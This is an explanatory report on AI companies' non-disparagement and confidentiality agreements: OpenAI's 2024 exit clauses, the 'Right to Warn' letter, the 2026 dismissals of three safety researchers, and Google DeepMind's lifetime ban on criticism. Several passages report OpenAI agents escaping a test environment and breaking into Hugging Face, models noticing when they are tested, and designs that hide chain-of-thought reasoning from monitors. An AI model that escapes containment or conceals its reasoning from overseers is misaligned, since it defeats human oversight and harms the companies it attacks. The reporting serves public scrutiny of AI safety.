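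Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They show that he approved OpenAI's power over its former employees' equity, but not that he had read the relevant clauses, and a chief executive may well sign long legal documents without reading every page. Business Insider was more careful, reporting that Vox had questioned his claim not to have known. Even on the most generous reading, Altman didn't find out what he was signing, though it could cost employees most of their pay.

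Kwon's explanation is more damaging in one respect, because it implies that OpenAI had known about the problem for several weeks when Vox exposed it. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. Altman announced the change only after the article came out.

### Releasing people from a secret promise

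On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had signed. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI said the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

The next day OpenAI wrote to former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the message released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, and quotes its promise that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units".

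The messages differed in legally important ways. One recipient quoted OpenAI as saying it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left the contract in place. Another was explicitly released from the bans on criticism and soliciting, but from nothing else. The former employee at METR noted that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it wasn't clear what effect an email from OpenAI alone could have.

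Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce that he was free to speak, then realised that the secrecy clause still barred him from revealing he had ever been restricted. He asked the company's human resources department for permission and kept quiet until it agreed.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited every former employee who was free of OpenAI's agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more conspicuous. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The idea came from "warrant canaries", public statements that a company has never received a secret government demand for its customers' data, which the company can quietly remove if it receives one.

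AIWI later stated as fact that the agreements "had already bound over 500 former OpenAI employees for life", but the figure was an estimate. It was based on an incomplete list of former staff and the assumption that most of them had signed, and several people on the list wrote in to say they hadn't. The small number of confirmed releases also can't show how many people remained bound, since many may not have wanted to discuss the matter in public.

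Some people on the list had moved into jobs that involved judging AI companies. They included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The authors did not know whether these three had signed, and asked them to say if they were free. One commenter thought the worry exaggerated, because people in such posts usually avoid criticising individual companies for fear of seeming partisan. But a regulator who keeps quiet to remain impartial can still speak up if she finds something alarming, whereas one who has signed away the right to criticise a company can't do so safely. If she also had to keep the agreement secret, nobody else would know about the conflict of interest.

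### The request for a right to warn

OpenAI's concession changed less than the publicity suggested. The former employee at METR explained that confidentiality agreements still forbade any criticism based on what someone had seen inside a lab.

On 4 June thirteen people asked for that to change in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

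Seven of the thirteen signatories were former OpenAI employees, and four still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six people signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees and two former ones. Nanda was the only person who signed by name while working at one of the companies the letter addressed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

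The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Nor would it punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take their concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about its technology with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
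4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The word "hindering" is well chosen, because it covers a company that lets someone keep her shares but refuses to let her sell them. Vox had asked OpenAI about that tactic in May. The company replied that former employees had "historically" been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change. Vox urged it to promise never to exclude anyone from selling for criticising it or refusing to sign.

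"Verifiably" matters too, since staff would otherwise have to take the company's word that it couldn't trace a message.

Companies had most reason to resist the last request, since it would sometimes protect a person who broke a confidentiality agreement. The signatories limited the request by accepting that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to tell the public directly, which gave companies an incentive to build the channel quickly.

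The letter left open who would decide whether a process had failed. Suppose an engineer reports that a model is unsafe, and the board hires an independent expert, who disagrees with her. She may sincerely think the process has failed, while the board thinks it has worked. If her opinion is enough, the company can't rely on its confidentiality agreements at all, but if the board's opinion is enough, employees have very little protection. An independent organisation could settle such disputes, but under the letter's proposal it would only receive concerns.

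### Too few details?

In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Platformer was sympathetic to the signatories but disappointed by how little they revealed. Kokotajlo had told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. His only specific complaint in the Times article concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some employees thought that Microsoft had added a new version of GPT-4 to it before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions, or explain what safe development would look like.

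Platformer itself pointed out that the signatories were complaining about agreements that stopped them from giving details. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

Confidentiality is a fair explanation for the letter's lack of detail, but someone who knew nothing in particular could have given the same explanation as someone who knew of an impending disaster, and readers couldn't tell them apart. Readers could reasonably treat the letter as weak evidence that OpenAI's models were dangerous and still support its requests, because an anonymous channel to a regulator is useful when the public can't check a claim for itself.

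Confidentiality also doesn't explain everything that was missing. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that Kokotajlo also told The New York Times he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that it would destroy humanity at 70%. He could have defended forecasts like these largely from published research, and doubters had no reason to change their minds just because an insider held them. He also said that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards, and that Altman had claimed to agree but had changed very little. That claim is specific, but only he and Altman may be able to confirm what was said.

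In response to the letter, OpenAI told the newspaper that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. In that statement, OpenAI did not commit to any of the letter's four requests. It had set up an anonymous "integrity hotline", The Decoder reported, and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman.

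### The complaint to the SEC

Later that summer, OpenAI whistleblowers took the contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on investment and rewards people who report violations. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* summarises their seven-page letter, which The Washington Post had obtained. They alleged that OpenAI had broken the agency's rules in four ways:

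- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- It required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- It made them keep secret the agreements that contained these terms.
- It had them give up the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

These accusations are more serious than the complaint that OpenAI stopped people from criticising it in public. An employer may have a defensible reason to keep company secrets out of newspapers, but that reason doesn't justify keeping them from the agency that investigates fraud. If a worker needs her employer's permission to report fraud, the employer learns who plans to report it and can refuse.

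*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes contract language that forbids disparaging statements to "any third party" and mentions no exceptions. This is consistent with the first allegation, but the quote is only a few sentences from a long agreement, which could contain an exception elsewhere.

The complaint concerned securities law, so it offered little to a researcher who thought a model was dangerous but had no evidence that OpenAI had misled investors. Kokotajlo later told Patel that he wanted a simpler protection. He would make it clearly legal for people to tell the government that a company is secretly building something dangerous, even if the company could still fire them afterwards. He thought some people are held back mainly by fear of breaking the law.

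### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic's exit terms also came under suspicion in 2024. In an online discussion, a critic alleged that the company had asked at least one employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A full-time Anthropic employee replied that he had read his contract carefully, before signing it and again a few days earlier, and had found no such agreement. His answer didn't refute the allegation. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's current staff wouldn't have signed its non-disparagement agreement or even known about it, because it was part of the exit paperwork.

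Besides reading the employment contract, job applicants should ask for the exit documents and for any rules that let the company cancel shares or block their sale. At OpenAI, those rules were in the incorporation documents of a separate entity.

OpenAI came closest to granting the first of the four requests. It dropped the standard clause, released most former staff from it and promised not to cancel vested units, though it kept the exception for mutual agreements and, in May 2024, gave no firm promise about future share sales. Its hotline addressed part of the second request, but the signatories had also wanted staff to be able to reach regulators and an independent organisation, and to verify that nobody could identify them.

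Anonymity has since become harder to rely on. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out who could have seen the information. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who leaks trade secrets, but the same tool could also identify someone who leaks a warning. An employee considering an internal hotline might wonder what else the tool could search.

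That report is one of sixteen cases AIWI found in which insiders at AI and technology companies took concerns to journalists anonymously. Most date from between March 2025 and early 2026. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AIWI judged that in each case internal channels for the concern did not exist, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. AIWI worked from public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. Its sample would also make internal channels look bad even if they usually worked, because an employee whose company fixes a problem has little reason to call a reporter.

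AIWI credits Kokotajlo's refusal with influencing later whistleblower legislation in California and a bill in Congress, but says on the same page that the direct link is unknown. The effect on OpenAI's contracts is much easier to establish, because the company changed them within a week of Piper's article.

Google DeepMind was the other company whose staff signed the letter. If Sofia Liguori's description of her contract is accurate, the company still barred former employees from criticizing it more than two years after the letter.

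## OpenAI's dismissals over confidential information, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI kept its confidentiality rules in place when it made concessions in May 2024, and it has dismissed safety researchers for allegedly breaking such rules before and since.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the firings followed an internal investigation, and that it was not clear what OpenAI accused the two men of leaking. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked there before moving to reasoning research. Former employees later claimed that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about its security practices.

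Office politics may also have counted against Aschenbrenner. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key part in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. About 95% of staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* found that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed. But Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo apparently hadn't signed either, and both later left by choice. Outsiders can't properly weigh these explanations without knowing what OpenAI thought had leaked.

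### Three safety researchers

Much more has come out about the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. All three have disputed OpenAI's reasons, and OpenAI has replied.

Much of the dispute concerns the chain of thought, the text in which recent AI models work through a problem before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour, although it is an imperfect record. Companies may be tempted by designs that perform better but write down less of their reasoning.

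In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, where he investigated why the chains of thought of its newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, where he was among the first to notice that models could tell when they were being tested. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also says she coined "pacing", the term for slowing AI development that a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made popular.

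In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a position paper that urged the industry to keep chains of thought readable. Wang was a co-author, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one too. On this subject, then, the three were pursuing a goal that Pachocki had publicly endorsed.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the subject became sensitive. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such a change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with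 two dozen members, including Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version with the company's secrets removed.

### METR's Hugging Face inquiry

Korbak dealt with outsiders mainly through a different project. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate.

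People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable. Records of what an agent did may also reveal how its developer built it, but an investigator who sees only some of the records can't say much about the rest.

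OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact for METR. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's offices for six days.

METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the agents' logs, so he was examining OpenAI's records at about the time he was trying to persuade AI companies not to build less readable models. Korbak's job included talking to METR's investigators about the attack, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal. But neither permission clearly covered the details of an unreleased model, and informal conversation between people who know each other can drift to other subjects.

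Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In late August, METR published its report, which showed how far OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Hindustan Times says the report helped lead to a national panic over AI safety.

### The leak and the phones

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, but would make less of its thinking visible. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) explains that the model runs each query through a loop several times, which leaves fewer readable traces. It adds that OpenAI was expected to make only limited use of the technique and that Astra's chain of thought should stay legible.

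Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he shared the worry that companies might race to build models nobody could monitor. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, wrote that he was extremely concerned. He warned that if OpenAI took the technique further, it could destroy people's ability to monitor chains of thought.

A week later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI what it had done to assess whether the change would affect oversight of its agents. The leak had evidently helped him question the company about a safety problem. OpenAI's rivals may also have learned from it that a valuable technique worked, so the company had a legitimate reason to look for the source.

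Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

Searching an employee's phone for evidence of a leak can also expose conversations with a lawyer, a reporter or a regulator, and colleagues who hear of the search may stop having such conversations. But OpenAI had no other way to inspect messages that staff had sent outside its systems. Outsiders don't know whether the three could have refused the search and kept their jobs.

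The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

Those deleted messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone passing on secrets would want to delete the traces, but so might a cautious person discussing a security breach. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley consider the setting a "basic security best practice". The researchers also lost messages that might have cleared them.

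Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. His denial doesn't cover what OpenAI staff told him, but the three researchers say they never shared the company's confidential information with anyone outside it. Korbak presumably means that he never did so without authorisation, since METR couldn't have investigated the attack without internal records. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

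### The reasons OpenAI gave

By their own accounts, the three heard different reasons, and none received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

**Tomek Korbak.** Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post. He said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

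Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal more specifically that OpenAI had objected to his dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages on Signal. These details fit his earlier statement, but they make OpenAI's objection easier to understand. A company could want an employee to talk to METR and still insist that he use a system that keeps a record.

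OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. If Korbak's account of his exit meeting is accurate, the company told him something different from what it told the press. OpenAI hasn't identified a message in which he revealed too much, or published a rule requiring METR's contacts to use only Slack.

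**Mikita Balesni.** KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as suggesting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that board members and senior executives knew of Balesni's work with other companies, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

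OpenAI has not publicly addressed Balesni's case separately, but it says all three broke clear policies. His account is plausible, though OpenAI may have seen two points differently. Permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt doesn't necessarily include permission to give him a copy. And a sentence that seems harmless to the person who wrote it could confirm a competitor's guess about a design. OpenAI could resolve both points by showing Balesni the limits of his permission and the passage it objected to.

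**Jasmine Wang.** OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. The IT department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox mixed with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove the access, and didn't share the contents with anyone.

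OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. This is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to how she used the access, which it hasn't said publicly. Wang's case seems the easiest to check, because her requests to IT and the log of messages she opened should still exist.

According to the letter, OpenAI staff were also saying that a board-level memo had been shared. Korbak and colleagues call this a mistaken assumption and say that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer.

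### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The first news reports supported the idea of a leak. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed The Wall Street Journal's report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI was vaguer in its statement that day, where it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". That could also describe reading a document without permission or using the wrong messaging app.

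Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on its safety work. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to behave in ways that had been normal until the week before. They also denied being the source for The Information and argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

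That argument is partly convincing, because an agreement not to pursue a technique is harder to reach once everyone has read that a leading company is using it and that it works. But the article also brought public pressure on OpenAI, including questions from Senator Blumenthal, and another employee who wanted readable models might have thought this pressure would do more good than the article did harm. The lack of a motive therefore makes it less likely that the three were responsible, but doesn't rule them out.

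They ended with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent assessors continuing access like that of employees, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR.
2. OpenAI and other frontier labs should not go ahead with developments that make models still harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring them.
3. OpenAI should reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

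OpenAI answered on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they didn't regard this as one.

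OpenAI said that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, according to KJZZ, but its note only partly accommodates them. OpenAI says in the note that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready, which meets much of the first request. On the second, it agrees that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, and lists its research on the subject, but it doesn't promise to hold back a design that would make monitoring harder. On the third, it says that it encourages debate and that many of its researchers already work productively with outsiders, but it offers no new written rules.

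The research leaders declined to go into detail because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. Companies have good reasons for this, including the privacy of the people they dismiss. But Balesni had publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI could have done this privately, so privacy explains its silence towards the press better than it explains why the researchers received no written reason.

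### Breach or punishment?

OpenAI's explanation is believable on its face. Model designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic, which promised METR extensive access before OpenAI did, also withholds them. OpenAI questioned other employees about the leak and evidently found something about these three that it took more seriously. Its public statements have consistently cited the handling of information. If it punished people merely for wanting slower or more transparent development, the hundreds who signed the petition on pacing would have been obvious targets.

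The researchers also have a reasonable case. OpenAI had given Korbak the job of dealing with METR, and its leaders apparently knew about Balesni's work with other companies. The dismissals came about a month after METR's damaging report, and days after David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI's safety systems team and criticised the company in public. That same week, The New York Times reported that staff had warned executives about weak security and monitoring before some agents escaped, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). But this was his belief about OpenAI's motive, and the timing fits a genuine leak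 inquiry equally well, because the leak happened in the same weeks.

The two sides also seem to be using different standards. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". The researchers mostly say they followed the "norms" of the time, and they concede that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry during the work. Staff under pressure may well have adopted habits that everyone tolerated but no written policy allowed. The breach would then be real, but the researchers could fairly ask why OpenAI had let the same behaviour pass before. The EEOC's example of the saleswoman dismissed for a shift swap depends on a similar question.

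OpenAI could also have been sincere but mistaken. Investigators who suspected Greenblatt, and then found that employees had been deleting their messages to him, might have concluded that those employees couldn't be trusted, even if no one had shared a secret. That would be unfair to the researchers, but it wouldn't be punishment for what they had said about safety. Their colleagues might still become as cautious as if it were, because they would have learned that ordinary contact with a suspect could end a career.

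A handful of records could settle most of this:

| Record | Would support OpenAI if | Would support the researchers if |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policies from July to September 2026 | They forbade Signal for work with outsiders, or required approval for each document | They didn't cover these points, or existed only as drafts |
| Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt | It covered conversation only | It covered sharing the proposal |
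| The copy Greenblatt received, beside the internal one | It still contained details of an OpenAI design | It contained no such details |
| Wang's requests to IT and the mailbox log | She had opened or forwarded several of the executive's messages | She had opened one and reported it within minutes |
| The investigation's findings on other staff | OpenAI treated similar conduct by others in the same way | Others did the same and kept their jobs |

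OpenAI has nearly all of these records. An independent lawyer could compare the two versions of the proposal in confidence and report only whether the copy still contained a secret, so OpenAI wouldn't have to publish a secret design. Whether state law would protect the three even if they had broken a rule is a separate matter.

### Talking to assessors after the dismissals

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in making this claim and hasn't named the colleagues, though naming them would put them at risk. Still, one would expect this fear, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired can protect themselves only by avoiding all similar conversations, including those OpenAI would have allowed.

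This could weaken the outside assessments that OpenAI has promised. Even with a desk in the building and a login, someone from METR will learn less about an undocumented problem if the staff who know about it are afraid to tell her.

The researchers' more specific fear, that OpenAI would cut METR off, hasn't come true so far. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

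Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR the same month. Hindustan Times reports that METR's staff get access to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools, and that Anthropic says its employees should share information with them, except in certain categories. These include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

A rule like Anthropic's tells employees much more clearly what they may say, which is what Korbak and his colleagues asked of OpenAI. It would also have restricted the discussion Balesni wanted to have. An Anthropic employee who thought a new architecture was hiding a model's reasoning could presumably tell METR the reasoning had become harder to read, but might not be able to explain why. METR would then have to take the company's word about the cause or try to work it out from the model's behaviour.

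### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. A ruling on those claims wouldn't decide whether OpenAI treated the three researchers lawfully.

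Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, as saying that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its agents had done. He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

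If the case goes ahead, Bonta may seek the records of how OpenAI handled METR's inquiry. Some could show what the company told Korbak he was allowed to share.

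## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

In October 2026, while OpenAI and three researchers it had dismissed were arguing over leaked secrets, some Google DeepMind staff in London found that they had agreed in their contracts never to criticise Google. The ban applied even if they had no secrets to reveal, and it continued after they left the company.

### How the clause came to light

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on moving electricity through power grids more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she knew nothing at the time about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. She began campaigning against it inside the company in August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave. In April 2026 Google agreed to let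 the Pentagon use its AI in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using up sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

The BBC published its interview with her the next day. She told the BBC that the ban on criticising Google would, in principle, last "for the duration of my life". She later told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different".

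Also on 21 October, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to International Business Times UK, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports whose content and recipient qualify the person making them for legal protection from punishment. Kirsch says he complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed.

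The clause is better documented than many of the restraints that AI researchers complain about. Kirsch published its text, and The Washington Post read a contract that, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), set no end date for the ban. Google also acknowledged such terms when it announced that it had removed part of them for new staff. It is less clear how many people signed such a contract. Breese writes of an agreement "signed by Google employees", but International Business Times UK reports only that some of the British staff who checked their contracts found the clause.

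### What the critics wanted to say

Liguori and Kirsch both left over military uses of AI. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori with researchers who have quit other jobs because they fear AI will turn against humanity. Kirsch objected that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models, or even see much of how they were used. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* adds that the Pentagon contract restricts both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight.

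Their worries went beyond military uses of AI. In her resignation letter, Liguori called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* reports that Kirsch also thought Google's oversight was too weak for it to develop superintelligence safely.

The staff who protested afterwards spoke about AI risk more broadly. Liguori's interview had prompted them to look up their own contracts. Dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". One of the two employees who talked to The Washington Post said AI could have "very large impacts on humanity and democracy". NDTV quotes an employee as saying the public "deserves to know" about harms and often has no other way of finding out.

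Deleting the clause would only partly meet that complaint, because staff would still have to keep confidential information secret. Some press coverage missed this. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause an NDA, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes non-disparagement agreements as a way to stop workers from disclosing damaging information. The employees were asking for less than these articles suggest, so Google would risk less by agreeing.

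### Google's answer

On 30 October an executive responded to the internal discussion by telling staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said the company had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Taken together, the two statements leave staff in these positions:

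| | While working at Google | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff whose contracts contain the clause | The ban applies | The ban stays in the contract, but Google says it won't enforce it |
| New hires on the updated terms | The ban applies | No ban |

Neither statement helps someone who wants to criticise Google publicly and keep her job. The two employees who spoke to The Washington Post had as much reason to stay anonymous after the announcements as before.

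Breese credits Liguori with getting Google to back down. That seems fair for the promise not to enforce the clause, since the executive was responding to a discussion her interview started. The change for new hires is harder to credit to her, because "recently" could mean after the BBC interview, after Kirsch's complaint in September, or before anyone had complained.

Staff want Google to delete the ban from existing contracts too. The company had apparently announced nothing further by 9 November, when Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) covered the dispute.

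Promising not to enforce a clause protects employees less than deleting it, because a later executive may decide to enforce it. Reports also differ on how firm the promise was. NDTV says Google "would not" enforce the clause, whereas The A.V. Club says it "doesn't plan to", which would let Google change its plans without breaking its promise. A former employee might persuade a court to hold the company to what its executive said, but she would have to pay a lawyer to argue the case.

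### What section 43J covers

British law already voids part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. International Business Times UK explains that such a disclosure must involve information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of the law, or a danger to health and safety.

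The words "to the extent" are important, because section 43J leaves the rest of the ban in force. Imagine that a former DeepMind engineer wants to say one of three things:

- "Google told a hospital that its system had passed a safety test, and I saw the results showing that it failed." This is specific information about a danger to patients. If she takes it to a recipient the law recognises, Google probably can't use the clause against her.
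- "Google can't see how the Pentagon uses its models." This is close to what Kirsch said. It is a factual claim, but she would have to explain how it tends to show a danger or a breach of the law, and Google could dispute that.
- "Nobody should be building superintelligence, and Google is reckless to try." This is an opinion about a lawful activity. Unless she adds facts that point to a particular failure, section 43J probably doesn't help her.

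A warning that AI could kill everyone is about health and safety, so its subject wouldn't exclude it. But many such warnings are forecasts based on published research, and a forecast may not count as information that tends to show a failure.

Oddly, the engineer is therefore best protected when she reveals something specific from inside the company, which is also when she is most likely to expose a secret. If she offers a general opinion anyone could have formed from public sources, section 43J may not protect her from a ban on criticism. Other legal rules might still make the ban unenforceable, and one of the employees who spoke to The Washington Post doubted that it could be enforced.

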